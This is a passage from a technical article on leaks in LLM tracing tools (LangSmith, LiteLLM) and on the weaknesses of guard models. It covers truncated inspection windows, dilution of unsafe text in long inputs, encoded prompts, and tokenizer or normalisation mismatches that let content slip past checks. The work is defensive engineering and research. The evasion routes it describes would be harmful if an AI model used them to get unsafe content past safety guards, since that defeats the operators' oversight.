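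How much leaked depended on how an application created its traces. LangChain's own tracing component saved only the first token event of each run, according to Supermodel's *_llm_run_with_token_event()*, a listing of LangChain source code. An application that used this component would have stored the first word or so of a hidden answer, while one that used LangSmith's library directly would have stored all of it, even with the same setting.

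Version 0.5.19 of the JavaScript library and version 0.7.31 of the Python library fix the fault. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2583* (2026) lists every earlier Python release as affected because it doesn't identify which one introduced the problem. Upgrading affects only later uploads, so a team that relied on the option also has to delete its old streamed runs or wait for them to expire.

OSV rates the fault's severity as "medium", at 5.3 out of 10. That score is calculated for a low impact on confidentiality. With a high impact, the same formula gives 7.5, which seems more realistic for a service whose answers contain medical details. But both scores are calculated for an attacker who needs no account, and people usually need one to read a private trace.

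### Why masking the events is harder than it looks

Running the existing masking function on the events too fixes this if the function empties everything. But a function that searches for patterns misses any secret that spans two events, such as the bank's account number, just as it would when redacting a live stream one chunk at a time.

The format of the events also varies, so masking only the `token` field would miss some text. LangChain's *Event* describes an event's content as JSON whose shape depends on the event's name and the library that produced it. Applications can also add their own events with any content.

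A simpler remedy is to delete the text from token events and keep the times. Engineers can still measure how fast the answer arrived and read its masked version in `outputs`. The advisories don't describe how the fixed versions treat a key that spans several events, so teams that mask by pattern should test this case.

Other parts of a run need attention as well. LangChain's *Run (span) data format* lists 39 fields. Most contain identifiers, times or costs, but several can contain free text:

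| Field | What it can contain | What masks it |
|---|---|---|
| `inputs` | The prompt, or the arguments of a function | `hide_inputs` |
| `outputs` | The finished answer | `hide_outputs` |
| `events` | Streamed chunks, tool calls, custom events | Nothing, before the fix |
| `extra` | Metadata, such as a user's ID | `hide_metadata`, in the Python library |
| `error` | An error message with technical details | Nothing, in the older Python code |

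The last row is worth testing in current versions. The older LangSmith code copies the error text into the upload without masking it, and error messages often quote the data that caused them. For example, if a program expects JSON from the model and receives an ordinary sentence, the message may include that sentence. A developer can test for this by raising an error that contains a fake key and looking for the key in the trace.

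Masking can also miss deeply nested data. LangChain's *Redact secrets from traces* explains that LangSmith's built-in anonymizer, which applies a developer's patterns to inputs and outputs, searches ten levels of nested data by default. LangChain's sample code for a custom masking function has the same limit and returns anything deeper unchanged. Replacing the deeper data with a marker would be safer, since a missing value is easier to notice than a leaked one.

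According to LangChain, a masking function attached to a single step takes precedence over the one for the whole client. A developer who attaches such a function just to shorten a step's long output may therefore unintentionally turn off the client-wide masking for that step.

### LiteLLM's guardrail log

In the LiteLLM incident, a guardrail produced the copy that leaked. LiteLLM's gateway needs the headers of each incoming request while it handles the call, including the Authorization header, which usually contains an API key. It keeps them in an internal field called `secret_fields`, which should never reach a log.

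LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (18 March 2026) describes how the headers got into logs anyway. LiteLLM records what each customer-written guardrail returns so that operators can see its decision. Some guardrails returned the full request instead of a short verdict. LiteLLM's logging code didn't remove the internal fields from that result, so it logged the key in plain text.

It is easy to write a guardrail this way. One that removes phone numbers from prompts, for instance, could do so correctly on every request and still cause the leak if it edited a single message and returned the whole request object.

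Three conditions had to hold together:

- A custom guardrail returned the full request or another object that contained `secret_fields`.
- LiteLLM logged this result through its standard guardrail logging.
- Somebody had access to the resulting logs or traces.

The last two probably hold in most installations that anyone monitors, so the exposure depended mainly on how a customer had written the guardrail.

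Administrators could see the keys in LiteLLM's spend logs, which record the cost of requests. LiteLLM also exports traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and anyone with access to the system that received those traces could read the keys. Any other monitoring service that used the same guardrail data could also receive them.

LiteLLM rates the incident's severity as high and lists its duration as unknown. Anyone who found a key in a trace could use it to send requests as its owner until the owner replaced it. The bug itself did not let callers bypass authentication or directly access other customers' data.

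Version 1.82.3 fixes the logging. LiteLLM also advises operators of such guardrails to check whether they still have logs from the affected period, replace any credentials that may have appeared in them, and limit who can read logs and traces. Replacing the credentials matters most, because deleting a log doesn't protect a credential that someone has already copied.

Any check that reports on the data it examines can create the same risk. For example, a redactor that logs each match for debugging writes the secrets it has just removed to a new file, which may never pass through another redactor.

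LangSmith's masking and LiteLLM's logging both depended on developers knowing which fields were sensitive. A logger can instead copy only fields on an approved list, such as the guardrail's name, its verdict, the rule that matched and the running time. Any field later added to the request stays out of the log until a developer approves it. If a developer forgets to approve a field, the log lacks some debugging information, but no key is exposed. This method suits guardrail results, which have a few predictable parts, better than prompts and answers, where the sensitive text is inside the field that engineers want to read.

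### Where to redact a trace

A team can redact a trace in the application before export, at ingestion (when the trace service receives it) or on display.

| Where redaction happens | What it protects | What stays readable | What engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the application, before export | The trace service, its storage and its backups | The application's own logs, unless it redacts them too | The original value |
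| At ingestion, before storage | Stored traces, backups and later exports | The copy in transit, and copies sent to other services | The original value |
| On display | The screens of people without special permission | The stored trace and its backups | Nothing, if they have permission |

Redacting in the application protects the most sinks, but every application has to do it correctly. A client that also shortens long fields has to redact them first. Grafana offers redaction kits for four programming languages, which developers must turn on. By default, the kits don't redact users' messages, so that engineers can still read content such as a database query pasted into a chat. A key pasted there also stays readable unless the developer changes another setting.

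Grafana's documentation is inconsistent about whether the kits scan the model's answers. One passage says they scan all assistant text with the most reliable patterns, but the list of limits further down says they don't scan generated text at all. A developer who needs this protection can test this by sending a fake key through the model and checking whether it appears in the trace.

Redaction at ingestion doesn't depend on each application's developer. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes rules that are on by default for every project. They replace a credential with `[SECRET]` and keep the text around it, so an engineer can still see that a tool read a key from a configuration file. LangWatch can also count leaked secrets without storing them. However, it still receives each secret before redacting it.

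LangWatch considers excessive masking as serious a bug as a leak. Some of its rules mask a value only if it looks like a real credential, so that commit hashes and other harmless identifiers stay readable. These rules should remove a random password that follows the words "the admin password is", but they may leave a simple one such as "sunshine".

Redacting in the application or at ingestion might not have prevented the two leaks. LangSmith's masking already ran in the application and missed a field. Redaction at ingestion would also have missed the bank's account number if it had searched each event separately. For LiteLLM, an outside trace service could have caught many of the keys, because they often follow the word "Bearer" in the header. But it couldn't have removed them from the spend logs, which LiteLLM shows in its own interface.

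Redacting data only when it is displayed keeps the most information for debugging, but anyone who gets into the database or a backup can read everything. This makes sense for names and addresses that support staff sometimes need, especially with encryption and a separate permission, as in Bifrost's reversible modes. It makes little sense for keys, because an engineer almost never needs the actual value to find a fault. A practical arrangement is to remove keys in the application, scan again at ingestion for any that got through, and restrict access to the personal data that remains.

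Newer LangSmith tools make early redaction easier. LangChain now lets Python developers mark individual credentials as secret, and its tracing plugins for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor apply redaction patterns by default. If a customer's contract forbids storing anything, LangChain suggests turning tracing off for that customer's requests. This prevents traces from leaking fields that someone forgot to redact, but it also leaves engineers with no trace to examine if something goes wrong.

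### Finding leaks with planted secrets

Documentation and code review can miss a copy that nobody knows about. It is more direct to put fake secrets into a system, use it normally and search every sink for them.

In *Hardening redaction in my-pi with evals and telemetry*, the developer Scott Spence describes such a test for my-pi, his coding agent. He filled a folder with realistic configuration files, logs and source code that contained fake secrets, each with a unique fingerprint. He gave the agent risky tasks, such as summarising the configuration or inspecting a private key. Afterwards, a scanner searched the saved sessions and an index of past sessions.

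The first run used only the mildest task, summarising a configuration file, and the scanner reported nine hits in the agent's answers and tool results. After ruling out errors in the test, Spence found several gaps in the redactor. It missed some spellings of the AWS secret key's name and passwords in ordinary sentences. It also masked the first line of a private key but left the key itself readable.

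Spence added rules for these cases and for six more kinds of key that he found by comparing his patterns with another tool's. He then ran six tasks, in which the agent made 38 tool calls and 25 requests to model providers. The scanner found no leaks.

He also recorded how many tool calls each task made. Without these counts, a task that crashed before opening any file would look the same as one in which the redactor worked. The clean result came when Spence asked the agent to list secrets directly, but the agent made only one tool call in that task, so the redactor may have had little to do.

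Six clean tasks are weak evidence. If each task had the same independent chance p of a leak, the chance of seeing no leak in six would be

(1 − p)⁶.

The chance of seeing no leaks in six tasks is still 5% when the redactor leaks in about 39% of such tasks. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore cannot rule out a leak rate of more than a third. Bringing the upper limit on the leak rate below 1% would take 299 tasks without a leak. Counting the 38 tool calls instead of the six tasks would overstate the result, because calls within a task often read the same files, and some may not have touched a secret.

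Spence had also changed the rules after seeing what leaked, so the second run mainly showed that the new rules caught the secrets he had written them for. A better test would hold back some secret formats until the rules are finished. Repeating the same task would help less, because a pattern that misses a secret will miss it every time. Spence accepts that patterns will always miss something, and he values the test for finding gaps he can close.

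A team can find leaks like LangSmith's and LiteLLM's by planting a different fake secret in every place where text can enter: the prompt, a request header, a tool result, the metadata and an error message. If one of the secrets turns up in the logs or traces, the team can tell which path leaked. For LiteLLM, the team would send a fake key in the Authorization header, run each custom guardrail, and search both the spend logs and the exported traces.

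Finding LangSmith's leak requires a different search. A scanner that looked for 44172290 in the bank's stored run would find nothing, because the number is split between two events with a timestamp between them. The scanner has to join the text of all token events before searching, or it will report the trace as clean even though it contains the entire answer.

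## Guard models that read only part of the input

A guard model that reads only the start of a prompt misses everything after it. A guard model's inspection window, the longest stretch of text it reads at once, is often a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, while the model it protects may accept hundreds of thousands. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide to a small guard model that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, gives a window of 512 tokens. If a customer of the bank attaches a 32,000-token contract, that window covers 1.6% of it.

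Some step before the guard therefore has to shorten or divide the text. The simplest way is to cut a copy for the guard and leave the original alone:

```
excerpt = first 512 tokens of prompt
if guard(excerpt) is unsafe: stop
answer = model(prompt)
```

The guard works as designed on the excerpt. The last line then sends the model 31,488 tokens that no guard has read, and the log records a passed check. This is a wrong-coverage fault. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit it.

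### HaloGuard's sliding window

Astroware AI released HaloGuard 1.0, a pair of open guard models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, in July 2026. The models check prompts before the protected model receives them. Their training examples had at most 1,200 tokens, so longer inputs need special treatment.

HaloGuard uses a sliding window to cover the whole input. It divides the input into windows of equal length, each starting a fixed number of tokens (the stride) after the previous one. The guard classifies each window separately and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. If the stride is shorter than the window, neighbouring windows overlap, so a passage that one window cuts in two can fit whole in the next.

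With a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens needs four windows, starting at positions 0, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144. Truncation needs only one, so the sliding window takes about four times as much work. HaloGuard's normal check therefore reads a single window before the model call, and the sliding window is meant mainly for a slower, separate pass that doesn't delay the request.

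In the normal check, the operator's software can truncate a long input, route it elsewhere or send it to the sliding window. If it truncates the input and leaves the rest to the slow pass, all of the input is checked, but the model may answer before that pass ends. A late verdict can still help the operator find abusive accounts.

HaloGuard also offers a different kind of second pass, in which the 4-billion-parameter model reviews prompts that the smaller model classified with low confidence. This can improve borderline verdicts, but it doesn't cover more of the input. If the smaller model passes a harmless first page with high confidence, the larger model never receives the document.

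The sliding windows don't depend on each other, so an operator who can afford more hardware can scan them in parallel before the model call without a long wait. Meta recommends scanning the segments of a long prompt this way.

### What the overlap guarantees and what it costs

The window length and the stride determine how long a passage can be and still lie whole in some window. Let the windows have w tokens and start at positions 0, s, 2s and so on until they reach the end of the text. Take a passage of m tokens that starts at position p. Some window starts at p or at most s − 1 tokens before it. In the worst case, s − 1 of that window's w tokens come before the passage, which leaves room for w − s + 1. The passage is therefore certain to fit if

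m ≤ w − s + 1.

For w = 512 and s = 256, the limit is 257 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. If a 258-token passage starts at position 255, neither of the first two windows contains all of it, because the first ends one token too early and the second starts one token too late.

A text of n tokens, if it is longer than one window, needs

N = (n − w) / s, rounded up, plus 1

windows. For the contract of 32,000 tokens this is 31,488 / 256 + 1 = 124. As with repeated checks on a stream, each extra window adds to the false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless window with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless input is

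1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.1% and 124 windows, this is about 12%. The table gives results for other settings with the same text and q.

| Window | Stride | Longest passage certain to lie whole in a window | Windows | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 1 token | 63 | 6.1% |
| 512 | 256 | 257 tokens | 124 | 11.7% |
| 512 | 128 | 385 tokens | 247 | 21.9% |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,049 tokens | 15 | 1.5% |

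Without overlap, only a single token is guaranteed to fit within one window, since a boundary can split any longer passage. Reducing the stride from 256 to 128 tokens makes the guaranteed length 50% longer, but doubles the computation and nearly doubles the false alarms.

To raise false alarms on only 1% of such contracts, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 12,000 of the windows it checks, since each contract has 124. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven public benchmarks. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would flag more than 99% of the contracts. The pages of an ordinary contract are probably easier to judge than benchmark prompts, but a threshold that works well for single prompts may still be far too sensitive for 124 windows, so an operator should measure false alarms on whole documents of the expected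 length.

The guarantee ensures only that the guard reads a short passage whole, so the guard may still fail to recognise it. The guarantee also doesn't cover problems that appear only when somebody compares distant parts of a text, such as a summary on the last page that contradicts a clause on the first.

The longest window, in the last row of the table, looks best in every column under the assumption that the guard classifies 4,096 tokens as accurately as 512.

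### Why a longer window is not enough

Vendors have lengthened their windows quickly. In Model Armor, Google Cloud's commercial guardrail service, the filter for attempts to override instructions handled 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 in July 2025 and 65,536 in August 2026 (*Model Armor release notes*, 2026).

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how well guard models handle longer inputs. They took short texts labeled safe or unsafe from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded them with harmless Wikipedia passages, producing 30,400 inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They ran 13 guard models on these inputs. Two of the models ran in both a strict and a loose mode, making 15 configurations in total.

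Recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flagged) fell by an average of 50 percentage points across the 15 between the shortest and longest inputs. The table shows five of the 15.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
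| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 is the clearest evidence that context window length is not the main problem. The model it derives from accepts about 128,000 tokens, so even the longest test inputs fitted. But Llama Guard 3's recall had already fallen by more than 25 percentage points at 1,024 words, or about three pages.

The share of safe texts that the guards passed changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. But at the longest length, between 6.5% and 40% of the outputs from four models were not in the required format, so they gave no usable verdict. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. In a product, the result depends on the surrounding code. Code that treats a failed check as a passed one, as OpenAI's library does by default, would let those inputs through.

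Recall could fall because the input is longer or because unsafe text makes up a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers also tested long inputs made up only of copies of the same unsafe text. Recall fell by 18 points on these, compared with 51 points on the matching inputs with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from diluting the unsafe text. The rest may come from effects of length, such as inputs exceeding a guard's context window.

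The mechanism that Chen and colleagues propose has to do with attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier token influences the current one. Attention gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an unsafe passage has 100 tokens, each with 20 times the weight of a filler token. With 300 filler tokens, the passage receives

100 × 20 / (100 × 20 + 300) = 87%

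of the attention. With 40,000 filler tokens it receives less than 5%, although the passage itself has not changed. Real models are less tidy than this. In the six guards that the researchers examined, the passage's share of attention at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five. The guard's preference for the verdict "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with it. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage in inputs of 8,192 words or more, recall rose from 48% to 70%.

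*LongGuard* found that recall depended on where the unsafe passage appeared in the input. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the same for several guards that read from left to right, but a guard built on a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words anywhere in a text, stayed close to its best score at every position. Tests of long-window guards should therefore vary both input length and the position of the unsafe passage.

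### What chunking and sharpening restored

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that need no new training. The first divides the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole input if any chunk is unsafe. HaloGuard uses the same method but overlaps its chunks. Without overlap, a boundary between 512-word chunks would split a randomly placed 100-word passage about 19% of the time.

The second remedy, attention sharpening, changes the guard model's internals. A model has many attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, and a small fraction of them account for much of its ability to find the unsafe passage. Sharpening divides the raw attention scores in those heads by a number τ below 1 before the model turns them into weights. If τ is 0.5, a token with 20 times the weight of another gets 20² = 400 times as much. In the example with 40,000 filler tokens, the passage's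 share rises from 5% to 50%.

Both remedies ran only when the guard had first classified the input as safe. Their settings came from a table, based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer. The figures below are averages over six guards, with F1 again out of 100.

| | Guard alone | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the researchers' own test | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
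| Safe texts wrongly flagged in that test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Text processed for the longest inputs, relative to one check | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

For the longest inputs, chunking raised F1 from 40 to 79. Across all five test sets, the average gain was 22 points for chunking and 13 for sharpening. PolyGuard, which was already among the best on long inputs, gained nothing from chunking. Sharpening requires changing the guard's internals, so operators can't use it on a guard that a vendor runs as a service.

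The same experiments can be used to check the false-alarm formula. With chunks of 512 words, the guards wrongly flagged 14% of safe inputs that filled one chunk, 22% of those with 8 chunks and 35% of those with 64. If the rise from one chunk to eight came from independent errors, each added chunk would have a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, and the guards would wrongly flag 64% of safe inputs with 64 chunks. The measured 35% is much lower, so the errors are not independent. Some texts probably trigger a guard repeatedly while others never do.

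The formula thus overstates the problem, but real documents may trigger more false alarms than this experiment did. Before the test, the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards flagged, and an operator can't do that with a customer's contract. Very small chunks also cause many false alarms. When the researchers divided the longest inputs into 512 chunks of 64 words, the guards wrongly flagged 75% of the safe inputs.

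### An encoder that stopped at 256 tokens

Truncation can also distract from a different weakness. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines kNNGuard, a guardrail that needs no training. It stores 50 examples of allowed inputs and 50 of rejected ones, and judges a new input by the examples most similar to it. To measure similarity, it compares a language model's internal states after the last token, and also the outputs of a small sentence encoder, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The encoder cuts every input at 256 tokens.

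Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on detecting harmful content and detecting hallucinations. In the hallucination task, each input contains a passage, a question and an answer, and the guardrail has to detect answers that the passage doesn't support. The table gives results for inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over two language models. A score of 1 means every bad input ranks above every good one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

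| Change | Harmful content, internal state | Harmful content, encoder | Hallucinations, internal state | Hallucinations, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| Long examples for long inputs | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.607 | 0.489 |
| New encoder without the cut | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.607 | 0.477 |
| Scoring in windows of about 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.467 |

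For harmful content, the largest early gain came from changing the stored examples. kNNGuard had been comparing long inputs with short examples, which was a problem because a language model's internal state shifts as a text gets longer. Adding windows then improved results further, as chunking did in *LongGuard*.

The encoder without the cut, however, scored 0.847, lower than the 0.894 with it, though it is also a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, so the first 256 tokens were about as informative as the middle or the last. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what the encoder would miss if the only harmful paragraph were on page ten, and a developer who tested only on this benchmark might conclude that the cut is harmless.

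Truncation alone does not explain the encoder's poor score on the hallucination task. The question and the answer come after the passage, so truncation removed both from every long input, and the score could not depend on the answer being judged. But the score stayed near 0.5 without truncation, even for short inputs that the encoder had always read in full. An encoder of this kind measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "The fee is 20 euros" and "the fee is 200 euros" are about the same thing, even if only one of them agrees with the contract.

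Comparing internal states worked for this task on short inputs, scoring above 0.99. On long inputs, using windows reduced the method's score from 0.607 to 0.562. A language model reads from left to right, and the answer comes last, so the model's state at any earlier point contains no information about the answer. If a check compares two parts of a text, every window must contain both. For the encoder, Ronchetti added the question and the answer to each piece of the passage, but that couldn't make up for what the encoder can't measure.

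Before trying to fix truncation, a developer can test the detector on inputs short enough to fit in its window. If it fails on those too, a longer window won't help.

### Choosing what to do with a long input

Refusing overlong input is the simplest policy, and it ensures that the guard model reads everything it lets through. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety accepts at most 10,000 characters in a request to its Prompt Shield. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can call this service, warns that longer prompts fail unless the gateway divides them. Refusing longer input suits a support chat, where few customers write that much, but not a tool for reading contracts, which are often longer.

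The application also has to act on a guard's refusal. A stored copy of Google Cloud's documentation from mid-2025 says that Model Armor's detection became less accurate above the token limit but that the service returned no error. According to the current page, a filter that finds nothing in an overlong text returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. This is an improvement only for applications that check for it. Code that blocks a request on `MATCH_FOUND` and forwards everything else will also forward skipped texts. It is safer to forward a text only if every filter returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. The limits also differ between filters. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is within the sensitive-data filter's limit of about 130,000 but exceeds the harmful-content filter's limit of 65,536. Model Armor also scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text.

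Dividing the input is the best general remedy for documents, and *LongGuard* gives the strongest evidence for it, though it makes the check more fragile. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, a guide to the AISIX gateway, describes a design that splits long text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters instead of truncating it, and checks each chunk in its own call. The time limit, three seconds in the guide's example, applies to each call. A text of 128,000 characters needs at least 13 calls, so the user could wait up to 39 seconds if the gateway makes them one after another. By default, the gateway blocks the request if any call fails. This is the safe choice, but it means that one failed call out of 13 will stop a harmless document.

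A larger guard model can reduce false alarms by rechecking flagged windows. In the example with 124 windows and a 0.1% error rate, about one in eight harmless contracts triggers a false alarm, so the larger guard would rarely have to run. If it wrongly confirmed one in twenty of those alarms, only about 0.6% of harmless contracts would remain blocked. It could also dismiss a real violation, so an operator has to measure both kinds of error.

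Using a guard with a longer window is reasonable only if the operator has measured its recall at that length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points where WildGuard lost 86, so the choice of model matters more than the advertised window length.

A company that runs the protected model itself can also use probes, small classifiers that read the activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. A probe has no separate context window, so it covers every token the model reads, with very little extra computation. But dilution affects probes too if they average their scores over all tokens. If a probe gives 50 harmful tokens a score of 1 and all others 0, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 500 tokens and 0.0016 in one of 32,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score,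 which is 1 in both prompts. In their experiments on requests for help with cyberattacks, probes trained on short prompts did much better on long ones with this change. Google DeepMind now uses probes to protect Gemini. The team also combined a probe with a language model that judges only the uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, and this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

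The last option is to give the model only what the guard has checked. In the code at the start of this section, that means changing one word:

```
answer = model(excerpt)
```

If the model receives only the excerpt that the guard read, no unread text can reach it, whatever the size of the guard's window. The model then can't use the rest of the document, so the application should tell the user where the excerpt ends. If the excerpt later goes to a log, the software still has to redact the document before cutting it. The software should pass on the excerpt as text rather than as a token count, because the guard and the model may count tokens differently.

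To apply this rule to a long document, an application can divide the document into sections and send each one to the model only after the guard has passed it. An assistant that retrieves the three most relevant pages of a contract, checks them and sends only those pages to the model needs neither a long window nor 124 checks. To test such a pipeline, a developer can place a sentence that the guard reliably flags at many positions in a long harmless document, including the very end. For every position, the pipeline should either send no request to the model or send one without the sentence.

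## Checking text in one form and using it in another

A guardrail may check an entire prompt in a different form from the one the model receives, because a later step can change the text. The same card number can appear in ordinary digits, in the wide digits that Japanese keyboard software produces, or inside an encoded attachment, and the bytes differ in each case. Two models may also split the same characters into different tokens. The result of checking one form is therefore little evidence about the others.

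### A card number in full-width digits

Full-width digits are each as wide as a Japanese character, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, lists them separately from ordinary digits. Suppose a customer of the bank types a card number in full-width digits. A redaction rule that looks for 16 digits from 0 to 9 will miss it. If a later step applies NFKC, a Unicode normalisation form that turns full-width digits into ordinary ones, the text will then contain the unredacted card number in ordinary digits.

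| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Redact, then normalise | `Card ４１１１１１１１１１１１１１１１` | `Card 4111111111111111` |
| Normalise, then redact | `Card 4111111111111111` | `Card [CARD]` |

When redaction runs before normalisation, the redactor finds nothing to mask, and normalisation then produces an ordinary card number. MITRE lists this mistake as CWE-180, though in this case nobody is attacking the bank.

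The choice of normalisation form matters as much as the order. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) distinguishes canonically equivalent texts, which should always look the same, from compatibility equivalents, which may look different. For example, "é" stored as one character is canonically equivalent to "e" plus an accent, while full-width and ordinary digits are compatibility equivalents. NFC unifies only canonical equivalents, so it would leave the card number in full-width digits, and the redactor would miss it in either order. NFKC unifies both kinds. Neither form merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".

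The same pattern can also match different text in different programming languages. In Python, `\d` matches full-width digits in ordinary text strings, but in JavaScript it matches only 0 to 9. A team that copies a tested rule from Python to JavaScript may stop catching full-width digits without seeing any error.

A pipeline may normalise text even if its developer never added such a step. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes a widely used library that can normalise text before splitting it into tokens. Hugging Face's *Components* lists NFKC and lower-casing among the available normalisers. If the protected model's tokeniser uses NFKC, it converts the prompt after all the checks on it have run.

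Normalisation also has to come before truncation, because it can lengthen text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ, NFKC can turn one character into 18. A text cut to 4,000 characters could therefore grow to as many as 72,000 if it is normalised afterwards. Truncating a text that is already normalised leaves it normalised.

Joining two normalised texts can produce text that is not normalised. If one chunk of a stream ends in "Jose" and the next begins with a separate accent, each chunk is in NFC, but the joined name is not. A redactor with "José" on its list, stored with a single "é", would miss it. Normalising the accumulated text again avoids this, similar to how nr-llm redacts its raw text again for each chunk.

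### Why two models split a word differently

Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text. To build the vocabulary, software starts with single bytes or characters, joins the pair that most often occurs together in a training text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, it applies the same merges in the order in which it learned them. Two small invented tokenisers show how the results can differ:

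| Tokeniser | Merges in the order learned | Tokens for "nowhere" |
|---|---|---|
| A | n+o, no+w, h+e, r+e, he+re | `now`, `here` |
| B | n+o, w+h, r+e, e+re, wh+ere | `no`, `where` |

The training text for A often contained "now" and "here", while B's often contained "where". Vocabulary size and the tokenization method also affect the split. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes Unigram, an alternative method that looks for the most probable split under a statistical model of word pieces.

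A guard model is trained on the tokens its own tokeniser produces. That tokeniser may split an unusual spelling into unfamiliar tokens, while the protected model's tokeniser splits it into familiar ones. *TokenBreak* (2025) found that this mismatch can make text classifiers miss content that the protected model still interprets correctly. The mismatch can occur even when both models receive the same bytes, because each tokenises them separately. A guard that uses the protected model's tokeniser avoids the problem, but customers of a commercial provider may not have that option.

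Even a single model can behave differently when the same text is split into different tokens. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split single tokens in two at 526 places in twenty sentences and measured how each split changed the probability of a given continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and the worst reduced its probability by a factor of 56. About 39% of the splits made it more likely.

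Software can produce unusual splits by accident, for example when a service tokenises its template and the user's text separately and then joins the two lists of tokens. If the template ends in "now" and the text begins with "here", tokeniser B produces `no`, `w`, `h`, `ere`, but it would split the joined word into `no`, `where`. Both lists decode to "nowhere", so a log that stores only text won't show the difference. Many tokenisers divide text into words first, so this rarely happens with them when the two parts meet at a space or a new line.

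Wolf and colleagues also trained models to respond consistently to different splits of a prompt. This made the models more robust to unusual splits but somewhat reduced their scores on standard benchmarks.

### Counting characters per token

A tokeniser can also help detect text in an unexpected form with little computation. Byte-pair encoding gives common words their own tokens but splits encoded text into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a paper from the software company JFrog, therefore divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser uses 128 tokens for 613 characters of an English speech, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

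The researchers took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and converted each into five forms: binary code, base64 (a common way to write data as letters and digits), a letter-substitution cipher, reversed text, and a spelling that swaps letters for digits. They then chose one threshold for each of four tokenisers. The last column below follows from the paper's accuracy figures but does not appear in the paper.

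| Tokeniser | Tokens in vocabulary | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other method | Ordinary prompts flagged, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

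For each tokeniser, the accuracy is identical for four quite different methods, probably because the filter caught almost all of the converted prompts and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, the share of ordinary prompts flagged is about twice the error rate, since each comparison contained equal numbers of ordinary and converted prompts.

At these rates, a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would flag between 4,000 and 12,000 of them. The real number could be higher, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Their data was also in English, and the method is much worse at separating encoded text from Chinese or Arabic. They propose adding GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise such scripts. It splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens, and each token decodes to at least one character, so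 the decoded pieces contain more characters than the original. For ordinary English, the two totals are equal. This check keeps the filter from mistaking Chinese for a cipher, but the paper doesn't test encoded text in those scripts.

Prompts that mix plain and encoded text are another weakness. Based on the averages from the speech, encoded tokens would have to make up about 69% of a prompt before the overall figure fell below GPT-4o's threshold, so an email with one encoded attachment could easily stay above it. The paper proposes checking a sliding window of a few tokens instead, but it gives only one example and no false-alarm rate. Small windows might flag many harmless messages, because account numbers and abbreviations also split into short tokens.

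This check adds almost no computation because the pipeline already tokenises every prompt. It seems better suited to choosing which texts to decode and check again than to blocking them outright, since an unusual form doesn't show whether the content is harmful.

### Secrets that change form

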